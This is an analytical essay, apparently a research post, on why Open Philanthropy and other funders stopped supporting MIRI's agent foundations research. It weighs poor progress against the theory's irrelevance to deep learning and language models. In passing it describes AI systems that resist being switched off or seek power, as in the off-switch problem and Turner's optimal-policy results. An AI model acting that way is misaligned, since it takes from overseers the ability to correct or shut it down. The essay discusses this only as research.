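By that standard, Open Philanthropy's blunt account of its 2016 grant deserves a lot of weight as evidence that its doubts were real. But MIRI's staff reviewed the page before publication, and it gives the main conclusions without the detailed reasoning. It also lists several reasons for making a grant at all. MIRI might attract more technical people to the problem, it had helped articulate the alignment problem early, and its staff had spent so much time on the review that Open Philanthropy felt they had earned a "participation grant", though this alone would not have justified the full amount. None of these is a claim that the theory would prove useful, so a grant can rest partly on things the three-factor model leaves out.

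Honest people can also give a true reason that is not the main one. In *Bostock*, the employers argued that the workers would say in conversation that they lost their jobs for being gay, not because of their sex. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that the conventions of conversation do not determine what counts as a but-for cause. People tend to mention whatever is new or interesting to the listener. A grantmaker whose bar was 0.045 might say "timelines" at a conference in 2023, when they were widely discussed, and leave out applicability, which mattered just as much.

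The commenter who answered Nesov suspected motivated reasoning, since people who have spent years on theory will look for arguments that it still matters when time is short. The same suspicion applies to a theorist who blames short timelines for a lost grant, because that explanation is easier to accept than poor results.

The most useful statements are those in which a funder says, before making a decision, what would change it. In 2016, Open Philanthropy wrote that it was unlikely to keep renewing its support two or three years later without a stronger case that the research was valuable, and that it would probably give more if such a case emerged. It increased its support in 2017 after an outside expert praised the research, which fits that statement.

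## The case that funders saw too little progress

According to the progress explanation, donors funded agent foundations for years, saw few results or results with little bearing on safety, and stopped funding it for that reason. Open Philanthropy's disappointment is easy to show because it published its opinion of the research in unusual detail. It is much harder to show that this disappointment ended the grants, because Open Philanthropy published its doubts in 2016 and afterwards recommended another $14.1 million for MIRI.

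### What the reviewers read in 2016

For Open Philanthropy's review, MIRI sent four papers and one result it had not yet written up, all chosen as noteworthy work from the previous 18 months. The selection favoured work by newer staff. Open Philanthropy had requested this because it wanted to know whether the next person MIRI hired would contribute anything, and because Paul Christiano, one of its own technical advisers, might have helped with MIRI's older work.

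Open Philanthropy's technical advisers for the review were Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them reviewed each paper in detail, and seven computer science professors and one graduate student wrote outside reviews. MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep the unwritten result confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey reviewed it, after MIRI presented it to them in person. Staff and advisers then spent a day discussing how good and relevant the work was.

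Open Philanthropy published nine of the reviews, covering three of the papers, in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). The best received paper was "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL", by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, which deals with software that may install a new version of itself after checking a proof that the new version is safe. Löb's theorem prevents such a program from trusting every proof in its own logic, so the paper uses a slightly weaker kind of trust. If the program can prove a statement by assuming that *n* extremely large infinite sets exist, it may treat the statement as true by assuming that *n* + 1 of them exist. A program could then go through *n* rounds of replacing itself, its successor *n* − 1 rounds, and so on. The outside reviewer guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to start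 such a project at once, and called the result an important milestone, but noted that nobody had yet tried the method on an actual self-updating program.

The two advisers who reviewed this paper were much less enthusiastic and questioned whether it mattered. One expected advanced AI systems to reason by rules of thumb and use logic only where it helped, and so never to run into the obstacle. The other was also sceptical, but thought that anyone who considered the question closed had probably not engaged with MIRI's argument. This adviser rated the paper about as promising as other safety research.

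"Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays", by Scott Garrabrant, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor, did worst. It is about learning to forecast the results of computations when some results arrive very late or never. One outside reviewer found gaps in the proofs, but thought an expert could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks and write them up correctly in another month or two. The same reviewer found it odd, "if not self-defeating", to study a shortage of computing power with an algorithm that assumes no shortage. Another outside reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two. These estimates differ by a factor of at least ten, so they are only a rough measure of the paper's difficulty, though both reviewers thought it was no great achievement.

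The remaining public reviews are of "Inductive Coherence", by Garrabrant, Fallenstein, Abram Demski and Soares. The paper presents a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes, while respecting logical relations between the statements. An outside reviewer objected that the procedure's running time grows as an exponential of an exponential, and wrote that MIRI's researchers were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities". One adviser made the more interesting objection that the paper guarantees only that the procedure will eventually behave well, while a safe system needs something else. A system that never spots a certain pattern can be safe if it stays suitably unsure, but a system with the guarantee could still be certain of something it had not proved, and act on it, as long as it would have corrected the mistake with more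 computation.

Open Philanthropy judged the work overall to be "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with Fallenstein and Kumar's paper as the notable exception. Its advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015, so 18 months at that rate would have cost about $2.5 million. Comparing the output with that sum is somewhat unfair to MIRI, since the money also paid for other staff and work, and the sample favoured recent hires. Even so, the comparison helps explain why a funder would hesitate.

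Open Philanthropy concluded that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risks of advanced AI compared with other research it might support. It called this conclusion particularly tentative, and some advisers thought versions of the research could be very valuable if done well. The advisers agreed most strongly that the work was "especially unlikely to be useful" if transformative AI arrived "within the next 20 years through deep-learning methods". That judgment would hold even if MIRI's theorems had been brilliant. The 2016 review is the best evidence for the progress explanation, but its firmest judgment is about how soon transformative AI would arrive and whether the research would apply to it.

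### Predictions that the reviews would be bad

MIRI did not dispute most of this. MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" and the criticisms reasonable, and said it had expected something like them. Before the reviews began, Soares had sent Open Philanthropy his mostly pessimistic estimates of how outside reviewers would rate each paper. He published the estimates in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016).

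| Paper | Soares's chance that an outside reviewer would call it good | What reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|
| "Optimal Predictors", an unfinished draft | 25% | Very mixed, and still unpublished |
| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% | Two outside reviewers, neither impressed |
| "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" | 10% | One outside reviewer, who thought it an important milestone |
| "Asymptotic Convergence" | 8% | Two outside reviewers, both critical |

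He expected most reviewers to find the mathematics correct but not to see why the problem was worth solving. MIRI also told Open Philanthropy that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, unless they had time for much more discussion with the researchers. If that is right, the bad reviews were weak evidence, because they were likely either way. Open Philanthropy answered that it saw no convincing alternative way to judge the work, beyond the long conversations it was already having with MIRI and others.

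The forecasts were not perfect. Soares had said he would be quite surprised if anyone called "Asymptotic Convergence" incorrect, but a reviewer found gaps in its argument, and MIRI then posted clarifications. The reviewer of Fallenstein and Kumar's paper was far more positive than Soares had expected. So the reviews did depend on the papers' content, and a funder could reasonably learn something from them.

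Reviewers also missed things. One asked why "Asymptotic Convergence" ignored the simplest standard method, which gives more weight to forecasters with better records. Soares replied that the paper contains an example designed to make that method fail. A single coin toss decides a whole batch of outcomes, the batches keep getting longer, and nobody sees any result until the batch ends. After a long batch of heads, the standard method will trust whichever forecaster always says heads, although the best forecast for the next batch is still 50%. Soares conceded that the paper was not a large result and said he agreed with nearly all of the harshest outside review.

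### Why Open Philanthropy paid anyway

Open Philanthropy still thought giving $500,000 was better than giving nothing, partly because it did not fully trust its own assessment. Christiano, who had thought about these questions for longer than the other advisers, was also the most optimistic about MIRI. If he was right, the money could do a great deal of good, since ordinary research funders were unlikely to provide it. Open Philanthropy also liked having some researchers who took catastrophe unusually seriously and looked for ways standard approaches could go wrong. MIRI had just begun a second research agenda, on machine learning, which the advisers had not reviewed and might come to like more. Nearly everyone involved also thought MIRI deserved some support for its early work on the alignment problem, which it had been writing about since 2001.

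Open Philanthropy had trouble choosing an amount and thought it could defend anything up to $1.5 million a year. It chose the amount it thought would best signal its attitude, which was roughly what it expected to offer strong academic researchers.

It planned a deeper reassessment two years later, and expected to need at least one of three things to renew the grant: a stronger and easier-to-evaluate case that the theory was relevant, impressive results from the machine learning agenda, or some new benefit of another kind. MIRI could therefore have kept its funding without proving any new theorems about ideal agents.

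### Logical induction and the 2017 renewal

The unwritten result was logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Garrabrant and his colleagues published it in September 2016, shortly after the first grant. The method treats a claim's probability as the price of a contract that pays $1 if the claim turns out to be true. A logical inductor sets a price for every such contract and revises the prices daily, while traders bet against it. The traders are all the betting strategies that a computer can carry out reasonably quickly. The prices must not let any trader make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

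This condition is surprisingly strong. Suppose the price of every statement of the form "the 10ⁿth decimal digit of π is 7" stayed at 20 cents. A trader who sold a contract on each one would collect 20 cents each time and pay out $1 about one time in ten, for an average gain of 10 cents. These gains would grow without limit, so a logical inductor's price has to settle near 10 cents, unless some quick strategy can find a pattern in those digits. The same condition keeps prices logically consistent. If two statements cannot both be true and the market prices each of them at 60 cents, a trader who sells both collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1.

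"Asymptotic Convergence" had achieved the first kind of good behaviour, learning from observed frequencies, and "Inductive Coherence" had achieved the second, respecting logical relations. Soares explained that neither paper was compelling on its own. MIRI cared about them because the simple methods for the two goals conflicted, and the attempt to reconcile them produced logical induction. In a mostly negative review of "Inductive Coherence", one of the advisers had remarked that the difficulty of reconciling the two goals might be the more interesting part.

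But logical induction does not answer the adviser's main complaint. Its guarantees are also about what happens eventually, with no date by which the prices must be good, and the algorithm is far too slow to use.

The result nevertheless brought MIRI more funding. In 2017, Open Philanthropy renewed its support sooner than planned, at two and a half times the yearly amount, after a machine learning researcher wrote a very positive review of logical induction. The researcher was interested in AI safety, and both the field and at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers considered them outstanding. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with comparable credentials who was as excited about MIRI's research. It said it would not usually offer a lab such a grant on the strength of one review, but this review added to its earlier reasons for supporting MIRI.

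A second reason, unrelated to MIRI's work, was that Open Philanthropy had become less worried that a large grant to MIRI might look like a strong endorsement. In 2016 it had made few grants in AI safety, but by late 2017 it had made several others.

On balance, the advisers remained sceptical of the research's value, though it had become more convincing that the research had some real chance of being extremely valuable. The renewal is the clearest case of a funder responding to progress in agent foundations, and it took only one excellent reader to secure $1.25 million a year.

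### Growing grants and unchanged doubts

If doubts about progress had been enough to end the grants, they should have done so by 2019. Instead, the funding grew, although Open Philanthropy said in 2019 that its view of the pros and cons had not changed and used the same words about the far larger 2020 grant. It mentioned no new result in either announcement.

A committee set the size of these two grants, a job that a single programme officer had done before, and this change may explain the growth. Its members read material from several organisations, discussed it, and voted on how to divide a fixed budget among the organisations, with the option of saving some for later. According to Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, the final figures were the averages of the votes.

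Averaging votes helps an organisation that people disagree strongly about. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two of five members vote to give MIRI nothing and the others vote for $2 million, $4 million and $6 million. MIRI gets the average, $2.4 million. If one of the two sceptics had decided alone as programme officer, it would have got nothing. So the grants could grow even if the typical opinion of MIRI's research had not changed since 2016.

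Open Philanthropy closed the committee in February 2022, just after the period covered by its last grant to MIRI, which had gone towards the 2020 and 2021 budgets. The closure also ended an arrangement reported by MIRI (2019), under which Open Philanthropy planned to use the committee to set the size of any future grants to MIRI. Two teams took over the committee's work, one for building capacity to deal with global catastrophic risks and one for effective altruism projects in global health and wellbeing. Open Philanthropy does not seem to have said whether either team ever considered MIRI.

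The timing suggests that the old doubts played a different role. They may have had little effect while a committee was averaging enthusiastic and unenthusiastic votes, then mattered again once somebody had to make a new case for MIRI. On this account, the disappointment of 2016 made the grants easy to drop, but something else determined when they were dropped. The only evidence for this is that the dates coincide, and the committee's end could just as easily have been irrelevant. MIRI already had plenty of money by then, and a team that wanted to support it could have done so.

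The progress explanation can account for the timing by itself only if somebody's opinion of the research fell between February 2020 and early 2022. One possible cause is that MIRI's leaders were losing hope in their main research programme from late 2020. A funder would hardly need outside reviewers to lower its opinion if the institute itself was disappointed. But that programme was mostly the newer, engineering-heavy work, so the leaders' disappointment is little evidence of whether Garrabrant and the other theorists were still producing good results. No published review of the theorists' work after 2017 shows what Open Philanthropy thought of it.

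Other funders' behaviour also fits this explanation poorly. Vanessa Kosoy wrote "Optimal Predictors", the draft that split the 2016 reviewers, and the LTFF was still funding her research after Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI had ended. If funders were responding to poor results, weaker theorists should have lost funding while stronger ones kept it. That may have happened, but nobody has published a comparison of theorists that could show it.

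### Disagreement about what progress would look like

The 2016 reviewers had to judge how hard it would be for someone else to derive MIRI's results. This is a normal question for mathematicians, but Eliezer Yudkowsky thought it was nearly backwards. In an email written before the reviews and later published by Soares, he argued that the useful ideas would have very simple cores. They might take three paragraphs to explain, and a reviewer who had not spent years on the problem would think anyone could have come up with them. He saw a hard-looking MIRI result as a sign that the researchers were still confused and grasping at complicated mathematics.

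Yudkowsky's example was the off switch. An AI system with a goal usually has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it cannot achieve the goal afterwards. People first joked about how dangerous it would be to hold the switch. Then the researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed "utility indifference", adjusting the system's goals so that it gains nothing by causing or preventing a shutdown. The original proposal failed, but Yudkowsky still counted it as a lot of progress, because a student who knows about it will see an open problem where others see none. He expected a solution for an idealised system with unlimited computing power to come later, and one that worked with real machine learning much later still.

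This is a reasonable picture of how some theories begin, and Yudkowsky mentions the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal models as a case where a simple core mattered more than the difficult theorems around it. But it gives a funder very little to go on, because a simple idea is hard to distinguish from a trivial one until other people start using it. Pearl's models passed that test when researchers in many fields took them up. Soares recognised the problem. He wrote that MIRI chose its questions partly by mathematical intuition, which was very difficult to pass on to others, and hoped that judging this intuition would become easier as MIRI built up a record of problems solved or not solved.

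In the 2016 review, the adviser who doubted the value of guarantees about eventual behaviour also looked in "Inductive Coherence" for what Yudkowsky wanted, a concept that would help people think about other systems, and did not find one. The adviser admitted that this was partly a matter of taste and that they had quite possibly misunderstood.

Soares attributed most of the disagreement to his being more pessimistic than the advisers about making advanced AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of advanced AI people build first. Someone who shares both views will count a new theory of reasoning as progress even if it does not fit any current system, because the aim is to inspire different systems, while those who reject them will think the theory answers the wrong question, however clever it is. More theorems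 could not have settled this disagreement. Logical induction convinced an expert of the work's quality, but the advisers still doubted its value.

### Does the field reward easy problems?

John Wentworth, who received the LTFF's largest grant for theory in 2022 and early 2023, has argued that the whole funding system favours visible results over important ones. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he calls this "streetlighting", after the joke about a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see.

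He imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob, on short grants. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when someone may have tampered with the sensors people use to check. After a few months she correctly concludes that she has made no headway, and moves to policy work. Bob works on debate, a scheme in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge who is right. He gets some small results and feels he is making progress, so he continues and funders keep paying him. Bob's results are easy to see, though it is hard to measure whether they make people safer.

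An example with invented numbers shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 100 people work on hard problems and 100 on easy ones, and each year half of the first group and 90% of the second get their grants renewed. After three years, about 12 people still work on the hard problems and 73 on the easy ones. The hard problems' share has fallen from a half to about a seventh, though no funder decided that they were unimportant.

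In both Wentworth's account and the progress explanation, funders stop paying people who have nothing to show, but the two differ on whether funders are right to do so. Wentworth allows that funders would "correctly see" that someone like Alice has no results, and that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. But he assumes without argument that most of the field is working on the wrong things, and he offers no data on grants. He also describes a gradual drift across many small grants, which fits the shrinking share of theory better than it fits one funder's decision not to renew one large grant.

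His remedy is to recruit people with roughly the technical ability of a physicist a few years past a doctorate, who he thinks can see a way into the hard problems. As evidence he cites ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory where he says many participants were making progress, but he does not name a result. He looks for "traction", meaning an actual route towards the central difficulty. A funder would have to rely on a small circle of experts to judge who has it, much as Open Philanthropy did in 2016.

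Readers on the forum LessWrong later scored the post, apparently in the winter of 2025–26, and their reviews show that the question is still unsettled. One reader, who gave it a negative score, wrote that the field was growing every year, "including many agent foundations approaches", and that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is a sensible choice of tractable problems. The reader added that most work in many fields is poor, so alignment is not unusual, and that people who attend ILIAD also disagree about the post. The point about growth is a fair reply to the claim that theory is dying, but more approaches don't necessarily mean more results.

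Another reader liked the post's account of how researchers avoid hard problems, but objected to judging research by whether it helps solve one given problem, as both Wentworth and the funders who turned theory down do. This reader thought that researchers with good taste can do great alignment work by following their curiosity, and that the field should aim at deep scientific understanding. Logical induction would count as progress by that standard, even if no one ever builds a safer system with it.

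## The case that deep learning and language models made the theory seem irrelevant

Open Philanthropy's firmest judgment in 2016 was that MIRI's theory would not fit the kind of AI that deep learning might soon produce. This original form of the applicability explanation concerns trained neural networks in general. A network's designers choose its structure and training data, and training then adjusts millions or billions of numbers to improve the outputs. The trained network contains no list of beliefs, goals or rules of inference that a theorem about ideal reasoning could refer to.

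After 2020, some researchers added that language models may not resemble the theory's ideal agent, which has a goal and picks whatever action best achieves it. A language model learns to continue text, and then to give answers that people rate highly, so it may have no goal of that kind. Someone could reject this claim and still accept the earlier one about deep learning. For example, nobody can find axioms inside a neural network that plays chess, but it chooses its moves only to win, so the ideal agent describes its behavior fairly well. Only the earlier claim can explain decisions that funders made before language models became impressive.

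### Dewey's estimate in 2017

In *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, Dewey estimated about a 25% chance that the finished theory would apply to advanced AI, and he had four reasons for such a low estimate.

Dewey had found no case in which anyone used a complete set of axioms to predict, explain or fix a fault in an AI system, or to design a system without the fault. AIXI and Solomonoff induction come closest to what MIRI wanted, and neither seemed to have helped with a real system. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he considered that a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI hoped for. He thought that if the theory were going to fit advanced systems, some early result should already fit current ones.

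Dewey also thought it would be extremely hard to connect the best systems of 2017 to axioms. Researchers who had tried to do so with modern machine learning had generally learned less than those who used other kinds of theory or ran experiments.

Dewey also worried that the ideal would take too much computation, so engineers would have to approximate it and might lose the property that made it attractive. In logical induction, for example, prices are reliable because no quick betting strategy can make unlimited profits from them. A version that a real computer could run might check only a thousand strategies, and the guarantee would cover only those. Dewey admitted that he had gathered no evidence about how serious this problem was.

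Finally, the theory's concepts might be the wrong ones. A neural network that predicts its next input may approximate Solomonoff induction, but knowing this might not help anyone work out how the network could fail.

Much of the remaining 25% came from the possibility that advanced AI would be quite different from the machine learning of the day. Dewey did not know how to get evidence about that possibility. He also thought the theory was less likely to apply if advanced AI came soon, so even this estimate depended partly on timelines.

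### Few advocates, and a better bet

His estimate fell to about 20% because the theory had few strong advocates among AI researchers, even among those he thought understood the risks well. He considered whether this was because MIRI worked outside academia and wrote in an unfamiliar style. But the 2016 reviewers had mostly described the papers accurately, and other topics that MIRI had proposed, such as how to specify what people value, had attracted well-known researchers, including Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley.

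MIRI's decision theory was an awkward case for this argument. Dewey was fairly sure it was a significant advance in philosophy, mostly because a few philosophers who had studied it seriously told him so, yet it too had won few advocates in the profession. He blamed this on social dynamics and poor communication. He did not excuse the rest of the theory the same way because no comparable group of AI researchers had vouched for it.

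One commenter objected that Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers all had a background in machine learning or favoured an approach based on it, so they might share a blind spot. Another replied that hardly anyone outside MIRI knew its work better than Paul Christiano, one of the four, who had started with MIRI's approach and then moved towards machine learning. The first commenter responded by naming several others who had discussed MIRI's problems on its research forum. Christiano's change of mind is better evidence than the opinion of someone who never took the theory seriously, but one person's change of mind doesn't rule out a shared blind spot.

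The last cut, from 20% to about 10%, came from comparing the theory with its main alternative, training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve. Dewey put 75%, with a question mark, beside the claim that other research of this kind looked more promising. He argued that if people endorse each step of a system's reasoning, a very harmful decision could only come from a chain of steps they had endorsed.

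The training would not have to be perfect either. Dewey quoted Christiano's argument that a system needs only the vaguest understanding of people to know that they do not want it to kill them. On this argument, a system that roughly understands what people want will ask before acting and will not manipulate the answer, which gives people a chance to correct its remaining mistakes. Dewey also expected that if researchers turned out to need the theory, failures in earlier systems would probably alert them, though he allowed that some failures would appear only once a system was very capable.

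Dewey's numbers suggest he thought the theory was more likely to be useful if learning from people failed. If the 75% is the chance that learning from people works and leaves the theory nothing to add, and the theory's prospects were the same either way, the chance that it helped would be 20% × 25%, or 5%. To reach 10%, the theory would have to be useful in 40% of the cases where learning from people fails. That fits Dewey's remark that serious problems with learning from people would make him more optimistic about the theory.

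In the one detailed estimate that Open Philanthropy's lead on the subject published, doubts about applicability lower the figure from certainty to 25%. On the logarithmic accounting used earlier, that step makes up about 60% of the fall to 10%. The lack of advocates accounts for 10% of the fall and the comparison with the rival for 30%. The comparison would be an objection even if the theory described neural networks perfectly.

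Commenters attacked this comparison the most. One worried that Christiano's plan looked better only because fewer people had tried to find faults in it. Christiano answered that his plan was concrete enough to criticise, since he was already writing code, and that MIRI would face some of the same problems. Solomonoff induction and logical inductors can go wrong in new situations much as trained networks do. He concluded that it made sense to work on the problems the two approaches shared.

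Dewey still saw reasons to fund MIRI despite the 10% estimate. Given the quality of its staff, he thought it would be wrong to give MIRI's view as little as a 1% chance of being closer to the truth than his own, and few other funders would support the work. But he expected most of the value of his grants to come from training people who understood both machine learning and its risks, and the theory was a poor way to train them. He was ambivalent about funding MIRI's growth. About three months later, after the enthusiastic review of logical induction, Open Philanthropy made the larger 2017 grant, so support rose that year even though the estimate of the theory's applicability was low.

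### What Soares claimed for the theory

In his reply, Soares conceded that Dewey's remark about the missing precedents was reasonable. He said AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas the field already used, such as preferring simple hypotheses and searching ahead through possible actions.

Soares's examples of useful theory were Claude Shannon's theory of information, Alan Turing's theory of computation and Bayesian probability, none of which completely describes any machine. Engineers use Bayesian arguments to justify a method or to see why it works, and Soares expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to be useful in a similar way. He also thought ways of directing an AI system's reasoning at the right problem would be especially hard to improvise late in development. Without a theory, designers would have to rely more on guesswork.

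A commenter offered a modest version of this idea, drawn from software engineering. Programs that run several processes at once often break because two processes change the same data or wait for each other forever. Engineers can specify the behavior they want in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must eventually or always happen, such as "every process that requests the file will eventually get it". The logic doesn't cover the program's speed, its appearance or much else, but it helps with what it does cover. A theory of agents might similarly give designers a list of properties to check.

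Dewey suggested testing such hopes by seeing whether MIRI's theory could help explain how a program like AlphaGo fails. AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, faces a kind of logical uncertainty because it has to estimate the results of calculations too long to finish. Dewey had written that attempts to apply axioms to real systems were the most likely thing to raise his estimate, so a success would have done more for MIRI's case than another theorem about ideal reasoners.

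### What language models added

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, attacked the picture of the ideal agent more directly. He had helped prove that in many simplified environments, the optimal policy for most goals keeps options open and avoids shutdown. This seemed to support the fear that capable AI systems would seek power. He later warned against applying such results to trained systems, because training does not produce optimal policies.

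In 2022 Turner argued that researchers also misunderstand reward, the score that training uses to adjust a network. Suppose engineers reward a network for short, accurate summaries. Each reward strengthens whatever computations produced the rewarded summary. Nothing in this process requires the network to represent the reward, let alone pursue it. A theory about agents that maximise reward may therefore describe a system that nobody has built. He also complained that words like "deconfusion" protected theorists' ideas from testing, since many of those ideas predict nothing observable until AI capabilities start rising very rapidly.

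People worried about AI had long stressed how hard it would be to write down what humans value in a form that a machine could use. In 2023, Matthew Barnett argued that this part of the problem had turned out to be easier than MIRI's writers had suggested. He pointed out that GPT-4 could judge whether an outcome was good or bad about as sensibly as an ordinary person, and that engineers could use its judgments as the specification.

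Yudkowsky and others who shared MIRI's view answered that they had always expected a very capable system to understand human values, and that the hard part was making it act on them. Barnett replied that he meant more than understanding. He argued that researchers had expected to struggle to build an explicit, usable way to judge outcomes, and that they now had one.

Turner's argument, if it is right, directly undermines the relevance of agent foundations, because theorems about maximisers are of little use for understanding systems that do not maximise. Barnett's argument mostly concerns how to specify values, which Dewey had treated as separate from the core theory. It weakens the case for the theory indirectly, by making progress without it look more likely.

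Both arguments were published too late to have caused the lapse in Open Philanthropy's funding of MIRI. The last known grant had run out by early 2022, and GPT-4 appeared in March 2023. Someone at Open Philanthropy may have had similar thoughts after GPT-3, but the published arguments are more likely to explain why nobody reversed the lapse.

### Do agents on long tasks bring the theory back?

A chatbot that answers one question at a time is a weak example of an agent, but companies have since built systems around language models that use tools, notice when a step has failed, and keep working towards a result. Soares argued in 2023 that the ability to finish long tasks goes together with behaving as if one wants things, because a system that succeeds despite many unexpected obstacles must keep finding its way back to the goal, whatever its internal workings. If he is right, the ideal agent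 approximates AI systems better as their tasks get longer.

The argument supports only a partial revival of the theory. A system can spend a day pursuing the task in its instructions and pursue a quite different one the next day. The theory's agents have the same preferences in all situations, and results such as resistance to being switched off follow from that stability. Whether training on long tasks creates such stable goals is an empirical question that theorems cannot answer.

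Some of the old puzzles fit language models surprisingly well. In one, two copies of a program must each make a choice without communicating. A company may now run thousands of copies of one model at once. Their choices are correlated because they share the same parameters, although different instructions and random variation in their outputs make the correlation imperfect. Still, this resemblance does not mean the theory has a useful solution.

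Researchers who know the field well disagree about whether deep learning made the theory irrelevant. In *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (Ngo, 2026), Richard Ngo, formerly of OpenAI, concedes the critics' main factual point, that events have vindicated Christiano's idea of "prosaic" AI, meaning advanced AI built without any fundamentally new insight into intelligence. But he thinks MIRI and Christiano both drew the wrong conclusion, because they valued an understanding of intelligence mainly as a way to build a safe system from scratch. He thinks researchers could instead use that understanding to align a neural network that others have built without it, which is why he is now enthusiastic about agent foundations.

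Ngo also blames social pressure for part of the shift. In a passage quoted in *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, he says researchers traded clarity about advanced AI for "conformity to the ML ontology", meaning machine learning's own way of dividing up the subject. If he is right, some people judged the theory irrelevant because their colleagues did. That is hard to show, and the 2016 advisers had given technical reasons.

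An earlier post in his series, *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment*, drew a comment from someone who came to agent foundations very early and originated the main result on "Löbian cooperation", which shows how programs that can read each other's code may cooperate by proving things about each other. The commenter wrote that he did not see much connection between the field and the AIs now in development. He considered the field an extremely enjoyable branch of mathematics and philosophy, and left it to others to decide whether it deserved money. Theorists have an incentive to claim that their subject matters, so his remark deserves more weight than the same remark from a critic.

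Another commenter thought intelligence was probably too complicated for theories like those of physics. Ngo answered that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or life before Darwin, and that a subject always looks messy to those who do not yet understand it. That is a fair point, but some subjects have stayed messy, and a funder cannot tell from the comparison whether intelligence is one of them.

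### Which arguments for the theory survive

In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, a paper funded by the Long-Term Future Fund, Rice and Manheim (2022) distinguished four arguments for the theory, which supporters and critics had often conflated. Each argument requires the theory to do something different, so deep learning threatens some more than others.

| Case | What the theory must provide | Does it have to describe trained networks? |
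|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some knowledge that helps with safety | No |
| Deconfusion | Clearer ideas about agency and reasoning, with or without a finished theory | No, but the ideas must help people who work on networks |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build one safe advanced system | No, because the new system would take the networks' place |
| Prediction | A theory that foresees roughly how any agent will act | Yes |

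Precise specification needs at least one advanced system that people understand and can build, while prediction has to work for every system, including a neural network whose internal reasoning nobody can read.

The objection that the theory does not describe networks is therefore strongest against the claim that the theory would help with prediction. No researcher at MIRI seems to have made this claim, according to Rice and Manheim, although critics such as Dewey appear to have had something like it in mind. John Wentworth did make it, comparing the theory he wants to statistical mechanics, which adds nothing in principle to the laws governing single particles but lets people predict how a gas behaves in practice. His natural abstraction research is a bet that the objection is wrong, and experiments on networks could show it failing.

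The argument for precise specification still holds in principle, because a theory for building a different kind of AI does not need to describe the present kind. But somebody would have to build that AI before the companies that train ever larger networks reach advanced AI, and language models made that much less plausible. It is also unclear whether a sufficiently precise theory exists. Rice and Manheim call a theory precise if people can build at least two further levels on top of it, as economists tried to do in going from individual preferences to markets and then to inflation and recessions. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, expects that MIRI's theories will never be this precise.

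Of the ambitious arguments for agent foundations, the argument that it reduces confusion holds up best against deep learning. Abram Demski, a MIRI theorist, said he did not believe there was a "true" theory of rationality to find. He worked on agent foundations because AI safety seemed fairly hopeless while people remained so confused about agency. People who train networks can also be confused about goals and agents, and Ngo's present enthusiasm seems to be for reducing this kind of confusion. But experiments on networks also reduce confusion, and a clearer concept that does not lead to an exact theory may be too far from any engineering decision to change it.

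The claim that the theory has some incidental use is almost impossible to refute. For example, Wei Dai, a longtime writer on decision theory, argued that the subject helps people recognise failures caused by flawed ways of making decisions. But such a benefit will rarely exceed that of other work a funder could support. Dai stopped working on decision theory partly because he feared that it would advance AI capabilities more than safety. It is hard to share that fear and also believe that the theory has no bearing on real systems.

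According to Rice and Manheim, the theory is a promising agenda only if AI safety matters, research on the safety of machine learning is unlikely to succeed, and at least one of the three ambitious cases holds. The second condition doesn't depend on whether the theory is true or applicable, so a funder who becomes more hopeful about training language models to behave well can lose interest in agent foundations without changing their view of the theory. Dewey's last step, from 20% to 10%, was already a change of this kind.

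### The research that funders chose instead

If doubts about applicability drove funding decisions, funders should have stopped paying for theories of ideal agents but kept paying for theories of trained networks. Open Philanthropy's calls for proposals partly test this prediction.

In October 2021 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for alignment projects that work with deep learning systems, offering each up to $1 million over at most two years. The four directions it named were measuring and forecasting risks, improving the human feedback that trains AI systems, interpretability (working out what happens inside a network) and making AI systems truthful. The work on human feedback was close to the alternative Dewey had preferred in 2017. Applications closed on 10 January 2022, around the time MIRI's last grant ran out. A project on decision theory or logical uncertainty did not qualify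 unless it involved deep learning, even if it could finish quickly.

Because of its timing, the call is the best evidence that applicability mattered to Open Philanthropy when the grants lapsed, but it is still indirect. The call did not replace general grants to institutes, and a funder can open a programme for one kind of research while continuing to support another.

In February 2025 Open Philanthropy made a broader call, expecting to spend about $40 million in five months on 21 areas of technical research. Most were experiments on existing models, such as trying to make them misbehave or to detect deception from their internal activity. Two were theoretical work on trained networks, one on why training settles on one solution when many would fit the data, and the other on how to estimate the chance of misbehaviour too rare to show up in tests. Another area covered work to clarify the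 risks of powerful AI, and another covered unconventional ideas for aligning superintelligence. Agent foundations was not an area of its own, though a theorist could have tried applying under either of those last two.

Funding had been modest before then. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy, Transformer's main funder, spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight in 2024. A grant to MIRI on the 2020 scale, at $3.85 million a year, would have taken nearly a third of that, so any theoretical work seeking that much money faced strong competition.

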